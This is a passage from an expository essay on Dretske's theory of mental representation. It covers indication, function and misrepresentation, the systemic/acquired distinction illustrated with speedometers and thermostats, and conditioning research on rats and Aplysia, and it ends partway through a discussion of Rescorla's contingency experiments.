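# Dretske's distinction between systemic and acquired representation, in animals and machines

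## How a physical state can stand for something: indication and function

Fred Dretske (1932–2013) was an American philosopher who wrote on knowledge, perception and the mind. From 1981 onwards, much of his work tried to explain, in terms a natural scientist could accept, what makes a brain state about something outside the brain. His answer is that an internal state represents a condition when it has the function of indicating that condition, much as a fuel gauge has the function of indicating how much fuel is in the tank. In *Naturalizing the Mind* (1995), he divided representations by the source of their functions. Systemic representations get their functions from the sensory system they belong to, and in animals these functions come from evolution. Acquired representations get theirs as an individual learns. Dretske identified experiences with systemic representations and thoughts with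 acquired ones.

### The puzzle about meaning

A belief that it is raining is about the weather, and it is false if the sky is clear. Dretske, like most philosophers of mind, held that the belief is also a pattern of activity among neurons. It is hard to see how such a pattern could be about anything, or be false. Papineau (2016), in *Teleosemantics*, raises this question using the thought that Saturn has forty-five moons, which is about something far from the thinker's brain. Printed sentences may get their meaning from people who interpret them, but this can't explain all meaning. To interpret a sentence is to connect it with a thought, and if the thought needed an interpreter too, the explanation would never end. So some states must have meaning in their own right, which Papineau calls original meaning.

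An older argument, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* tentatively credits to Roderick Chisholm, makes the problem worse. A physical relation holds only between things that exist, so if the sun shines on a garden, there is a sun and a garden. But a child can hope to meet a unicorn even though unicorns don't exist.

Causation is the obvious candidate for explaining how a physical state can be about something, but it leaves no room for mistakes. If a burst pipe wets a street and a passer-by infers rain, the mistake is in the inference, not in the wet street. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of someone who glimpses crumpled paper blowing about and sees it as a cat. If the person's inner state meant whatever caused it, it would mean paper, and there would be no error. Many philosophers therefore hold that something must be able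 to misrepresent in order to count as a representation.

### Indication

Dretske begins with indication, a relation that is common in nature and needs no mind. A tree in a seasonal climate adds a ring a year, so a trunk with eighty rings indicates eighty years of growth, whether or not anyone counts the rings. It would not have eighty rings unless the tree had grown for that long. Stich (1990), in *Building Belief*, a commentary on Dretske's book *Explaining Behavior* (1988), emphasizes the dependence expressed by that "unless". One state indicates another only if the first depends on the second in this way.

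A stricter version appears in Dretske's *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1983). He writes there of signals that carry information, and in *Aspects of Cognitive Representation* (1984) he explains that by information he means just what a state indicates. A signal r carries the information that s is F when

P(s is F | r and k) = 1, while P(s is F | k) < 1.

The letter k stands for whatever the receiver already knows about the possibilities, and can be omitted when the receiver knows nothing relevant. A fuel gauge carries the information that some fuel is left if the probability that some is left, given the reading, is 1. The second half of the definition excludes conditions that were certain before the signal came.

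Dretske gives three arguments that a signal carries the information that a thing is red only if it makes the probability that the thing is red exactly 1. First, if 0.9 were enough, a signal that made it 0.91 probable that a thing is red and 0.91 probable that it is round would carry both pieces of information. But if the two are independent, the probability that the thing is both is only about 0.83, so the signal would not carry the information that it is red and round. Dretske finds this unacceptable. Second, he wants information to survive copying. By his xerox principle, if C carries the information that B, and B carries the information that A, then C carries the information that A. With a threshold of 0.9 and a probability of 0.91 at each link, the probability from end to end can fall below 0.9, and C would then not carry the information that A, even though each link met the threshold.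 Third, someone who draws a ball unseen from a bag of 94 red balls and 6 white ones does not know that the ball is red, and Dretske asks why we should credit that person with the information that it is.

Very little in the world seems to meet this standard. A voltmeter's spring can weaken, so that the needle settles at 5 when the voltage is 4. Dretske replies that we always reckon such probabilities against a background that we hold fixed, which he calls the channel conditions. An engineer who counted every conceivable fault as noise would find no information anywhere, just as someone who counted dust and stray molecules would never find an empty refrigerator. He grants that there is "a certain arbitrary or pragmatic element" in what we hold fixed. This is a significant concession, because he wanted information to be in the world before any mind was. Dan Lloyd's looser definition would avoid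 it, since according to *Lloyd's Dialectical Theory of Representation* (1994) he asks only that the state alter the probability of the condition. But a relation that loose does not obey the xerox principle.

*Explaining Behavior* explicitly allows indication to depend on local conditions. A ringing doorbell indicates that someone is at the door where Dretske lives, but not, as Stich notes, in a neighbourhood where animals regularly press the buttons. An animal's internal signs may likewise be reliable only in its natural habitat. Within those limits, a sign must still depend on what it indicates, not just match it by coincidence. A thermometer that reads 72°F carries information about the room it hangs in, but not about a room across town that happens to be equally warm.

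### Why an indicator does not yet represent

In this sense, a state indicates a condition only if the condition holds, so it cannot indicate the condition falsely. If a tree grew two rings in one year, its rings would fail to indicate its age rather than misindicate it. Dretske says that false information is no more a kind of information than a decoy duck is a kind of duck. Beliefs are different, because a false belief has just as much content as a true one.

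An indicator also indicates many things at once. A signal that carries the information that a figure is a square also carries the information that it is a rectangle and a parallelogram, and that it is not a circle. The sound of a doorbell indicates that the bell is ringing, that the button is down and that someone is at the door. But a person can believe that someone is at the door without having any belief about the button.

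Indication is somewhat selective, a point Dretske emphasizes. Suppose every sphere in some region happens to be plastic. A neural state that depends on a thing's being spherical carries the information that the thing is a sphere, but not that it is plastic. Belief is similarly selective, since one can believe that a man is one's cousin without believing that he is Susan's husband, even though he is both. But belief can also separate properties that a law of nature ties together, which indication cannot do. Any state that carries the information that a glass holds water also carries the information that it holds oxygen atoms, yet a child can believe that the glass holds water while having no beliefs about oxygen.

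### What function adds

In the 1984 paper Dretske defines a representational system as one "whose function it is to indicate" how things stand with some other object, condition or magnitude, and he uses nearly the same words in *Explaining Behavior*. Stich uses the theory's example of the strip in a thermostat, which is made of two metals that expand at different rates, so that it curls as the temperature changes. In a drawer, the strip indicates how warm the drawer is but represents nothing. A designer who builds it into a thermostat, where its curling switches a furnace on and off, gives it the function of indicating the room's temperature, and its shape then represents that temperature.

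Something that has the function of indicating temperature can fail to perform it. Suppose that a knock bends the strip, and at 23°C it now takes up the position it used to take up at 17°C. That position no longer indicates a cold room, since it occurs when the room is warm. But the strip still has the function of indicating the room's temperature, and the position it has taken is the one for 17°C. So it misrepresents the room as being at 17°C.

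Function also narrows down what the strip represents. The strip's shape is reliably connected with several conditions, and the room's temperature is the one the designer put it there to indicate. It is harder to tell whether function can single out one condition as clearly when the indicator is inside an animal, and Stich doubts that it can.

A single instance of a state can be false and still keep its meaning, because that meaning comes from the role of the type. Dretske illustrates this in the *Précis* with a map. A patch of blue ink means that there is water at a certain place because map-makers use that type of mark to carry that information. If a careless map-maker puts blue where there is only sand, the patch still means that there is water there.

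The same idea partly answers Chisholm. Dretske's *Experience as Representation* describes a radar screen that shows the kind of blip an aircraft approaching from the east produces, although no aircraft is there. The blip still has the content that something is approaching from the east, because content depends on what blips of that kind have the function of indicating, and they can have that function even when the sky is empty. Dretske distinguishes this content from its vehicle, the physical thing on the screen or in the head that has the content. An experience of an orange pumpkin can therefore occur in a brain in which nothing is orange.

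### Assigned functions and natural ones

Thermostats, maps and radar sets all get their functions from people. *Explaining Behavior* distinguishes three types of representational system, which *The Nature of Consciousness* summarises. Type I systems consist of symbols, such as the marks on a map or in a code, that have no representational power of their own. People decide that blue ink on a map stands for water, and they must also make sure the ink's position matches the water's. The signs in a Type II system, such as a gauge, are causally connected to what they indicate, so people supply only their function. Air pressure moves a barometer's needle whatever anyone thinks, but people decide to mount the instrument in a cockpit, mark the dial in feet and use it to indicate altitude. In a Type III system, the indicators have functions that nobody assigned. If any such systems exist, animals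 are the most likely place to find them.

Functions that people assign are conventional. On Dretske's account, if people change how they use or regard an artifact, what it represents changes too, or it stops representing anything. Such functions cannot explain thought, because assigning them already requires thought. Dretske illustrates this in a passage from a 1994 essay, reproduced in the course notes *Robot Intentionality III*. A recipe for candy cannot list candy as an ingredient if it is meant to help anyone understand what candy is, even if the candy comes from someone else's kitchen. Similarly, a recipe for a mind cannot include other people's interpretations, so the theory needs natural functions, which nobody has to assign.

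Stich complains that Dretske never analyses the notion of function and relies on his readers' intuitions, but other philosophers had been working on it. Larry Wright proposed in the 1970s that the function of X is Z if Z is a result of X's being there and X is there because it does Z. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a counterexample that Wright himself came to accept. A man grips a live pole and the current stops him from letting go, so on this definition the function of his grip is to let the current through. Most later versions therefore define function in terms of selection. An organ's function is, roughly, what its ancestors did that led natural selection to preserve organs of that type. A pineal gland has the function of secreting melatonin even if it secretes none, and misrepresentation requires that something can have a function without performing it. To say that the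 gland ought to secrete melatonin is to state a fact about its history, without praise or blame.

Learning is the other proposed source of functions. A teacher shows a child birds and things that are not birds, with corrections, until some structure in the child's head responds consistently to the information that a thing is a bird. Dretske says in the *Précis* that how this happens is "a miracle" as far as he is concerned. If the child later looks at an aeroplane and says "bird", the aeroplane has activated a structure that developed to carry the information that something is a bird, and the child has a false belief. Nobody needs to have decided what that structure is for. The teacher has purposes, but on Dretske's view an animal can acquire such functions through conditioning, without a teacher.

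Theories that explain the content of mental states by their functions are called teleosemantic. Ruth Millikan and David Papineau published pioneering versions in 1984. The theories differ on which part of a system fixes the content. For Papineau, it is the part that uses the signal. Vervet monkeys look up when they hear the alarm call for eagles, which is the right thing to do if there is an eagle, so on his account the call represents an eagle. It would represent an eagle even if clouds and aeroplanes set off most of the calls, because missing an eagle is far more dangerous than looking up needlessly. He points out that the function of sperm is to fertilise an egg, even though few ever do.

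Dretske looks instead to what a state indicated when it acquired its function, so he faces a problem that Papineau does not. A call usually set off by clouds never met the strict standard for indication, so selection had no indicator of eagles to preserve. Dretske can reply that the call indicated something less specific, or that the clouds fall outside the channel conditions, but the second reply is strained if clouds are common. Godfrey-Smith argues in *Indication and adaptation* (1992) that the attempt in *Explaining Behavior* to combine correlation with function fails, though in a way that points towards a better theory. In *Semantics, teleological (teleosemantics)* (1998), he identifies a difficulty shared by all teleosemantic theories: if function depends on history, so does what an organism is thinking now.

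### From information to *Naturalizing the Mind*

Dretske came to this position in stages. *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981) is mainly about information. Function there is the information-carrying role that a neural structure acquires in learning, and the book separates experience from belief by format. An experience of an apple holds information about its colour, size and surroundings all together, as a photograph does, while the belief that it is an apple keeps only that one item. His paper "Misrepresentation" (1986) focused on error. As Feser (2010) recounts it, Dretske there distinguished natural meaning, or indication, from functional meaning, and suggested that biological needs give rise to functions that no one assigns. His example was a marine bacterium with a built-in magnetic sense. *Explaining Behavior* addressed how the content of an internal state could help to explain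 what an animal does, mainly by appeal to conditioning. *Naturalizing the Mind* then used indicator functions to account for experience as well as belief. Dretske later described its distinction between systemic and acquired representation as his earlier contrast of formats restated in terms of origin, with experience traced to the history of the species and belief to that of the individual.

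## Systemic and acquired representations: the distinction stated exactly

*Naturalizing the Mind* applies Dretske's definition of representation first to whole systems, then to their states. McIntyre (1999), in *Naturalizing Phenomenology*, explains that the property a system represents can take many values, as temperature can, and that the system indicates it by going into different states for different values. A thermometer's general function is to indicate temperature. Because its mercury rises and falls with the temperature, each height of the mercury has the narrower function of indicating a particular temperature, such as 20°C.

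Dretske calls this narrower function systemic. Fernández (2001), in a review also titled *Naturalizing the Mind*, explains that a state has a systemic function simply because it is a state of that system. A type of state gets an acquired function later, through something that happens to that type in particular. A systemic representation is a state that represents something through its systemic function, and an acquired representation is one that does so through an acquired function. The same state can be both a systemic and an acquired representation.

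Both functions concern properties, not particular objects. In McIntyre's example, a speedometer reading 50 represents his car as travelling at 50 km/h because it is in his car, and the same reading in another car would represent that car as travelling at that speed. Dretske treats the link to a particular car as a fact about how the instrument is connected, not as part of what the reading represents.

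### A speedometer with and without markings

In *Review of Naturalizing the Mind*, Skokowski explains the distinction with a speedometer whose dial is blank. The pointer's position depends in a lawlike way on the car's speed, and the instrument's function is to indicate that speed. So each position is a systemic representation of a speed, even though a driver could not tell from the dial which speed it represents.

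Suppose the pointer responds to how fast a wheel turns, and the car moves 1.9 metres with each turn. At 10 turns a second, the car travels at 19 metres a second, or 68.4 km/h, and the pointer swings to the two o'clock position. That position has the systemic function of indicating 68.4 km/h because an instrument of this design points there at that speed when everything works.

A mechanic now times the car over a measured distance and paints "68" at two o'clock. This is calibration, which Dretske uses as his model for learning. The position keeps its systemic function and acquires the function of indicating 68 km/h to the nearest whole number. The mechanic could have given it a different acquired function without changing the mechanism. If she had painted a green band up to 50 km/h and a red band above it, the two o'clock position would have acquired only the function of indicating a speed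 above 50 km/h.

The two functions can fail together or separately. If the owner fits smaller wheels, which carry the car only 1.7 metres a turn, then at 10 turns a second the pointer still stands at two o'clock but the car is doing 61.2 km/h, so both representations are false. If the wheels are the right size but the mechanic carelessly paints "90" at two o'clock, then when the car does 68.4 km/h, the pointer's position is correct as a systemic representation and false as an acquired one.

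The blank dial's representational content depends on the function its maker gave the instrument. The pointer responds directly to the wheel's rotation, and it indicates speed only as long as wheel size stays the same. If a factory builds the same mechanism for vehicles with wheels of different sizes and leaves each buyer to mark the dial, it is more natural to say that the instrument's systemic function is to indicate the wheel's rate of rotation. The two o'clock position then systemically represents 10 turns a second, and it represents speed only through the buyer's markings.

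Skokowski says that an empty dial may carry very precise information, but in a form the system can't use, whereas a calibrated representation can guide behaviour. In a car, the driver reads the markings and slows down. No one reads the dial inside an animal, so learning has to give the state its influence on what the animal does.

### Systemic does not mean evolved

Whether a function comes with the system or arrives later is separate from whether it is conventional or natural, so four combinations are possible. "Systemic" and "acquired" therefore do not mean "evolved" and "learned", though Dretske's main interest in animals can suggest that reading. The speedometer is a counterexample, since it did not evolve and does not learn.

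| | Conventional function | Natural function |
|---|---|---|
| **Systemic** | The pointer's position on a blank speedometer. The maker built the whole instrument to indicate speed. | A state of the visual system that occurs when something red is in view. Natural selection gave the system the function of indicating colour. |
| **Acquired** | The same position after a mechanic has painted "68" beside it. | A state in a child's brain that has come, through learning, to have the function of indicating daffodils. |

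The word "natural" can cause confusion. Fernández calls systemic functions natural in the sense that they are "determined by the design of the system". A blank speedometer has natural functions in that sense, but not in the sense that matters for Dretske's theory of mind, because people designed it for their own purpose.

On McIntyre's reading, for a system to get the natural function of indicating a property from evolution, indicating that property must be useful to the system, the information must be available for the system's further responses, and evolution must have selected the system for indicating it. Macpherson (2000), in *Representational Theories of Phenomenal Character*, points out that Dretske explicitly offers no argument for the claim that some natural indicators have such functions. Dretske takes the claim from biology, where people already speak of what the heart or the eye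 is for. Anyone who thinks this is only a manner of speaking will consider the right-hand column of the table empty.

### Experiences as systemic, thoughts as acquired

Dretske needs a further claim to connect these definitions with minds, because the definitions themselves don't mention them. Skokowski quotes the claim from page 15 of the book: "experiences are to be identified with states whose representational properties are systemic". Thoughts, for Dretske, are states whose representational properties are acquired. He uses "thoughts" for conceptual states in general, including beliefs, judgements and knowledge.

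Skokowski illustrates the claim with a child seeing a tree for the first time and an adult looking at it from the same angle. On Dretske's view their experiences are the same, because they have inherited the same kind of visual system and both systems are in the same state. Only the adult believes it is a tree, because no state of the child's has yet acquired the function of indicating trees.

Dretske (1981) had already argued in *Sensation and Perception* that the experience is there before the learning. His argument starts from experiments by the psychologist Heinrich Klüver, who trained monkeys to respond to the larger of two rectangles. The monkeys went on choosing the larger one when he changed the sizes of both. Dretske asks whether the rectangles looked different to the monkeys before the training. If they did not, it is hard to see how any schedule of rewards could have taught the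 monkeys to tell them apart. He concludes that the monkeys' experience already contained the information and that training taught them to use it. He says the same of a child learning to recognise daffodils. If she has sharp eyes and her teacher is short-sighted, she may be getting more information from the flowers than the teacher is, but only the teacher knows they are daffodils.

The other main support for the claim is that people seem to experience far more than they have concepts for. According to Skokowski, Dretske's example is that most people can experience hundreds of different colours but have only a few dozen categories for them. Similarly, many pointer positions fall within the red band on the speedometer, and all of them acquire the same function. In another of Dretske's cases, you glance at a playground and see 27 children. You believe that there are many, or more than a dozen,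 but unless you had time to count, you don't believe that there are 27. Experience can also change while belief stays the same. If someone briefly holds up seven cards and then eight, you may believe both times that there were seven, but Dretske holds that the two experiences differed.

He also cites experiments that George Sperling published in 1960. Sperling showed people nine or more letters for 50 milliseconds, and they could identify only three or four. But which ones they could identify depended on a marker that appeared 150 milliseconds after the letters had gone, so information about most of the letters must have survived until then. This is good evidence that the senses take in more than a person can report. Dretske also needs the surviving information to have been part of the person's experience, which the experiment alone does not establish.

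Even with that step granted, these cases show only that experience and belief differ in what they represent, not that the difference lies in where their functions come from. Someone could agree that we see more shades than we can name and still think that a lifetime of looking has changed how the shades look. Dretske allowed in 1981 that training may sometimes change perception, especially in the very young and in people who have recently gained their sight. He denied only that this happens whenever a mature subject learns something. The monkey argument likewise shows that some difference must register in the animal before training can build on it, but not that the difference must register in experience.

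### Innate and learned, nonconceptual and conceptual

*Fred Dretske, Naturalizing the Mind* (1997), a critical notice of the book, suggests how training could change the way things look without the new experiences counting as acquired representations, and so as thoughts. A sensory system may have, as part of its evolved function, the further function of adjusting its own precision. The notice mentions sustained, specialised use as one possible cause of such a change, and takes another from the biologist Margie Profet. She proposed that a woman's sense of smell becomes much more sensitive during pregnancy because this protected the fetus from toxins in common foods. If she is right, the more finely tuned states of smell are systemic even though they first occur in adult life, because their functions come from the system and its evolutionary history.

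So "systemic" does not mean "innate", which describes how a trait develops in the individual. Whether a function is systemic depends on what gives the state its job. The notice plausibly suggests that selection might favour adjustable senses because a system that can alter its precision may take fewer resources to build than one with every level of precision built in. It also points out that if the function of the whole system changes, and what an experience is like depends on that function, then a pregnant woman may share no taste experiences with her earlier self, a consequence it calls "rather extreme".

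Dretske also uses the contrast between nonconceptual and conceptual representation, which is closer to his own distinction. A state represents something nonconceptually if a creature can be in that state without having the concepts we would use to say what it represents. Dretske writes that seeing a clock's hand move is different from believing that it is moving. You can believe that the hour hand is moving without seeing it move, and bees and human infants see things move although they have no concept of movement. Similarly, a creature that cannot count can have a visual experience that represents the fingers on a hand as five.

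Yet the two contrasts don't have the same meaning. The marked speedometer has acquired representations but no concepts. And the fact that a state has an evolved function doesn't imply that the experience is nonconceptual. Macpherson observes that a brain state might represent something nonconceptually and still become an experience only in a creature that has the relevant concepts. She finds two arguments meant to show that experience is nonconceptual. The first is that a subject without the concepts can plausibly have the same experience as a subject who has them, as with the child and the adult at the tree. The second is that our experience is richer and finer-grained than our concepts. She also notes that the behaviour of animals and infants can't settle the matter for adults, because a creature that has concepts might have a different kind of experience.

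Some philosophers hold that experience has conceptual content. Macpherson quotes a test from Alan Millar, on which your experience presents something as an F exactly when you would take it to be an F if there were no "countervailing considerations". By this test, the adult's experience presents something as a tree and the child's does not. Philosophers on Dretske's side can accept this as one way to describe how things seem to someone, but they reply that it describes the belief that goes with the experience and leaves out what the child and the adult have in common.

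### The 1981 contrast: analogue and digital coding

Dretske's 1981 book distinguishes between analogue and digital formats, a contrast he later recast as the distinction between systemic and acquired representation. He uses "analogue" and "digital" in an unusual sense. A signal carries the information that s is F in digital form if it carries no further information about s beyond what is contained in s's being F. If it carries more specific information about s, it carries the information that s is F in analogue form. Dretske's example is the information that a cup has coffee in it. The sentence "The cup has coffee in it" carries this information in digital form. A photograph carries it in analogue form, because it can't show that there is coffee in the cup without also showing roughly how much there is and what the cup looks like.

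Dretske's example here is also a speedometer, but a different one. The vehicle can travel at any whole number of miles an hour from 0 to 99, and the pointer registers each speed. If all 100 speeds are equally likely, the pointer carries log₂ 100, or about 6.6, bits of information. A converter turns the pointer's reading into one of four tones, which tell a learner driver which gear to use. The lowest tone sounds from 0 to 14 mph, the next from 15 to 24, the third from 25 to 49 and the highest from 50 to 99. The third tone, which sounds at 43 mph, covers 25 of the 100 speeds, so it carries log₂ (100/25) = 2 bits. Averaged over all the speeds, the tones carry about 1.7 bits. They carry less information than the pointer, but they let the system treat 32 mph and 43 mph as the same. Dretske thought any classification requires this loss of information. In the 1981 theory, experience is like the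 pointer and belief is like the tone.

The 1981 and 1995 distinctions both separate experience from belief, but they use different tests and can classify the same instrument differently. The designer of the four-tone device gave each tone its function, so those functions are systemic, although each tone carries its information about the range of speeds in digital form. A mechanic who writes a number beside each of the pointer's 100 positions gives each position an acquired function without losing any information.

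Whether information is coded in analogue or digital form also depends on which piece of information is considered. The pointer at 43 carries the information that the speed is between 25 and 49 mph in analogue form, but it carries the information that the speed is exactly 43 mph in digital form, because it carries nothing more specific. Dretske says that every signal carries information in both forms. Whether a state counts as sensory by this test therefore depends on which piece of information some later stage extracts from it. Under the 1995 test, the answer depends on the history of the state's function and not on that later stage.

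When Dretske denied in 1981 that the four-tone device sees or knows anything, one limitation he already stressed was that it cannot learn. Its pointer registers speeds between 30 and 35 mph, but the device cannot develop a tone for just that range. Most living things can alter their converters as their needs change, and a child who learns a concept alters hers more or less permanently. In *Naturalizing the Mind*, Dretske makes this history of learning the mark of thought.

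### What makes a representation mental

The book's central claim, the Representational Thesis, is that all mental facts are representational facts and that all representational facts are facts about informational functions. The thesis does not imply that all representations are mental. For example, a marked speedometer has both systemic and acquired representations, but Dretske does not attribute experience or thought to it.

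For a systemic representation to be an experience, its function must be natural. The representation must belong to a sensory system that evolution selected to provide information, and the creature must be able to use that information to form beliefs. Dretske stated a similar requirement in 1981, when he wrote that "a system that cannot know cannot see". An endnote in the 1997 notice touches on an odd consequence of requiring a natural function. Any of us could turn out to be an artefact, in which case the functions of our internal states would presumably depend on what our makers intended. By Dretske's criterion, our sensory states would then have conventional functions and would not be experiences, even though everything might seem to us just as it does now.

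An acquired representation is a thought only if its function is also natural, which for Dretske means that the function came from the individual's own learning. A number painted on a dial does not meet this condition, however useful it is to a driver. Beliefs about one's own mind must meet it too. As Skokowski explains, the knowledge that one is having an experience of red is an acquired representation, and it requires concepts that experiencing red does not. Dretske accepts that children do not think of themselves as representing the world until they are three or four. He takes it as obvious that two-year-olds are conscious, so on his view children have experiences for some time before they can know that they have them.

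## How conditioning turns a signal in the brain into a representation

Dretske's account of thought requires functions that come from an individual's own learning, and he relies most on conditioning. Psychologists distinguish two forms. In classical conditioning, a reinforcer such as food or a shock follows a signal whatever the animal does. Ivan Pavlov gave dogs meat powder after a bell, and they came to salivate at the bell. In operant conditioning, the reinforcer depends on the animal's own behaviour, as when a rat gets food only if it presses a lever.

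Lockery and Stich (1989) point out in *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation* that classical and operant conditioning also differ in which movements an animal can learn to make. In classical conditioning, a dog learns to salivate at the bell, as it already does in response to meat powder without any training. In operant conditioning, the experimenter can reward almost any movement the animal happens to make. Dretske takes operant conditioning as his model in *Explaining Behavior* because it leads an internal state to cause a movement that it did not cause before.

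### Triggering and structuring causes

Suppose Fred walks to the kitchen because he wants a beer and believes there is one in the fridge. A biologist could in principle trace each contraction of his muscles to nerve impulses, and those impulses to earlier ones. If the belief is a state of his brain, it moves his legs through its electrical and chemical properties, and the content of the belief seems to add nothing to the explanation.

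Dretske's solution begins with a definition of behaviour. If Clyde pushes Bonnie's arm and it moves, the movement is not part of her behaviour, because its cause lies outside her. Dretske concludes that behaviour is a process in which an internal state, C, causes a bodily movement, M. The movement is only the product of that process.

Someone who asks why this process took place may want to know what set it off now, which Dretske calls its triggering cause. Or they may want to know its structuring cause, which is whatever made the system one in which C leads to M and not to some other movement.

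Lockery and Stich illustrate the difference between triggering and structuring causes with a friend's garage door that opens by itself as the day warms. Heat bends a strip in a thermostat, which closes a circuit and starts the motor. This fully explains the trigger, but a visitor will still wonder why anyone connected a thermostat to a garage door. Perhaps it was to cool the house, to let the dog out in warm weather, or as a joke. More detail about the circuit would not tell the visitor which. Dretske's own example, in *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior*, is a computer mouse. Moving the mouse triggers the cursor's movement, and the computer's hardware and programming are the structuring causes.

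Dretske can therefore accept that biological events trigger everything Fred does. He claims only that facts about what Fred's internal states mean are among the structuring causes. Those facts help explain why his brain is arranged so that those states move his legs in that direction.

### The rat and the lever

The standard illustration is a rat in a Skinner box, a cage with a lever and a food dispenser. In Stich's version, the experimenter closes a switch that both turns on a light in the box and connects the lever to the dispenser, so pressing the lever produces food only when the light is on. Let F be the condition that the light is on, C a state of the rat's visual system that indicates F, and M the movements that press the lever.

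Before training, the brain signal C occurs whenever the light comes on. C already indicates the light, but it doesn't affect whether the rat presses the lever. The rat sniffs about and grooms itself, and eventually leans on the lever by chance.

During training, the rat gets food when one of these accidental presses happens while the light is on, but not when it happens in the dark. The food therefore arrives just after C and the movements M have occurred together in the rat, and each time this happens, C becomes a little more likely to produce M. Other internal states, such as one that indicates the hum of a fan, are present just as often when pressing brings no food as when it does, so they gain no comparable control over M.

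After training, when the light comes on, C occurs and causes the hungry rat to press. Dretske says that reward has recruited C as a cause of M because of what C indicates, since a state that did not depend on the light would not have occurred at the right times. From then on, C has the function of indicating that the light is on, and so represents that it is on. If a fault in the rat's eye produces C in the dark, C misrepresents the light as being on, and the rat presses without getting a reward.

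Dretske says that C "acquires its semantics, a genuine meaning, at the very moment when" its indicating F starts to help explain what C does. Yet conditioning is usually gradual, so it is hard to find such a moment in the rat. If the first few rewards make pressing slightly more likely, then C's indicating the light already explains that slight tendency, and C seems to have its function already. One could instead say that C gets its function only when the rat presses reliably, but any threshold would be arbitrary. Most biological functions also lack a first moment, so this is not a serious objection. It does mean that, for some trials early in training, there may be no fact about whether a false alarm in the rat's visual system is an error of this new kind.

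In the terms of *Naturalizing the Mind*, C was probably a systemic representation before training began, because it belongs to a visual system that evolved to provide information. Training gives it an acquired function too, which does not depend on the experimenter's purposes. If fruit in some forest were easy to reach only when sunlight fell on a certain branch, an animal there could learn to climb when it saw the light.

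The scheme also explains why two animals' circuits differ, which a description of their present circuits would not. Lockery and Stich note that one rat may press when the light comes on while its identical twin does not. A biologist who compared their brains could find the connection that only one has. To explain why only one has it, she would need to know that pressing in the light had once brought that rat food.

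Dretske calls C a belief, or at least a proto-belief, a very simple state of the same general kind. He takes from Frank Ramsey and David Armstrong the idea that beliefs are maps "by means of which we steer". C carries information about the rat's surroundings, and the rat now uses that information to guide its behavior.

### Looking for C and M in a sea slug

For this to be true of real animals, their nervous systems must contain states like C and M, and learning must connect them in roughly the way described. Lockery and Stich checked this against the neurobiology of the 1980s. States like C were easy to find. Vernon Mountcastle had recorded cells in the 1950s whose activity varied with touch, and David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel had done the same for vision. There were also good candidates for the sites that produce movements, since stimulating the right part of the brain or spinal cord can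 make an animal blink, scratch or twitch.

Lockery and Stich turned to classical conditioning because much less was known about how operant conditioning connects internal states to movements. They argue that the difference does not matter for their purpose, because in both forms many internal states could gain control of the movement, and the one that does is the one that indicates the stimulus correlated with reinforcement. In the rat's case, the light is correlated with whether pressing produces food, while in Pavlov's case the bell is correlated with food directly.

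The main evidence comes from *Aplysia*, a large sea slug. According to *Fear conditioning in invertebrates*, researchers chose it because it has only about 20,000 neurons and they are big enough to record from easily. The slug breathes through a gill, which it pulls in when something touches its siphon, a fleshy spout. Sensory neurons in the siphon connect directly to the motor neurons that produce much of this movement. A shock to the tail makes the slug pull the gill in much harder, so the shock can serve as the reinforcer.

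In 1983 Robert Hawkins, Thomas Abrams, Thomas Carew and Eric Kandel conditioned this reflex. *The molecular biology of memory* describes their comparison. Some slugs felt a touch on the siphon just before each tail shock. Others got touches and shocks at unrelated times, or only one of the two. Gill withdrawal increased most in the slugs that got the touch and the shock in sequence. The unpaired group is an important control because a shock alone strengthens a slug's reaction to touch in general. In another version, the researchers touched each slug at two places, the siphon and a nearby part called the mantle shelf, and paired only one of them with shock. Only the reaction to touch at the paired place increased.

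The same selectivity appeared in single cells. Hawkins and his colleagues, and separately Edgar Walters and John Byrne, paired one sensory neuron's activity with tail shock but not another's. The paired neuron's connection to the motor neuron grew stronger than the unpaired one's, partly because a neuron that has just fired contains extra calcium. The shock releases a chemical that acts on the sensory neurons, and the calcium amplifies the chemical's effect, so the neuron releases more transmitter when it later fires. Researchers later also found changes on the receiving side of the synapse.

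Lockery and Stich see a close match with Dretske's scheme. Each sensory neuron indicates touch to one region of the siphon, so it can serve as a C, and the motor neuron serves as M. The shock strengthens only the connection from the sensory neuron whose stimulus came before the shock. Unlike the wires in a thermostat, this connection existed before training, though it was weak. Lockery and Stich reply that Dretske needs only that what C indicates helps explain why this connection grew stronger and the others did not, not that learning creates the connection.

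This reply is right about the wiring, but it omits a difference between the slug and the rat. The slug withdrew its gill when its siphon was touched even before training, and Dretske does not count inborn reactions as expressions of belief. Learning explains only why the trained slug withdraws so strongly. If the neuron acquires the function of indicating touch through training, that function can only concern the added strength of the response. The rat is a clearer case because the light did not tend to make it press before training.

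The single-cell experiments also raise the question of whether learning depends on what a neuron's firing indicates or only on the firing itself. The experimenters used an electrode to control exactly when a sensory neuron fired. Nothing had touched the slug at those moments, so the firing did not indicate a touch, but the synapse still became stronger. Sensory and motor neurons removed from the slug and grown in a dish indicate nothing about a siphon either, yet *Memory Synapses Are Defined by Distinct Molecular Complexes* reports that researchers can reproduce in them the changes that store a memory in the animal.

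So at the level of the synapse, the mechanism depends on when the neuron fires, not on whether its firing indicates anything. Dretske can accept this. In an ordinary slug, the neuron fires just before the shock because something has touched the siphon, so its dependence on touch explains the timing. In the dish, an experimenter sets the timing instead. The synapse changes in the same way, but what the neuron indicates is no part of the explanation, and Dretske should say that the neuron has gained no new function. No examination of the synapse could therefore reveal whether it serves a representation, because that depends on how the synapse came to be as it is.

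### Contingency

Dretske's claim that C gains control because of what it indicates would be hard to defend if conditioning required only that two events happen close together in time. Many psychologists assumed until the 1960s that this was enough. Robert Rescorla tested the assumption in a fear experiment published in 1968.

Rescorla first trained rats to press a bar steadily for food. He then exposed them to two-minute tones and occasional shocks, and varied the probability of a shock in two-minute periods with and without the tone. In three of the groups, the probability of a shock was 0.4 with the tone. Without the tone, it was 0 for one of these groups, 0.2 for another and 0.4 for the third. Since frightened rats stop pressing, he later measured their fear of the tone by how much it reduced their pressing.

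If pairing were enough, all three groups should have feared the tone equally, because the tone had come together with shock equally often. In fact the rats that got shocks only during the tone feared it most. Those with a probability of 0.2 outside the tone feared it less, and those with equal probabilities showed little or no fear of it. The rats' fear followed the difference

P(shock | tone) − P(shock | no tone),

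which psychologists call the contingency between the two events. In the three groups it was 0.4, 0.2 and 0.

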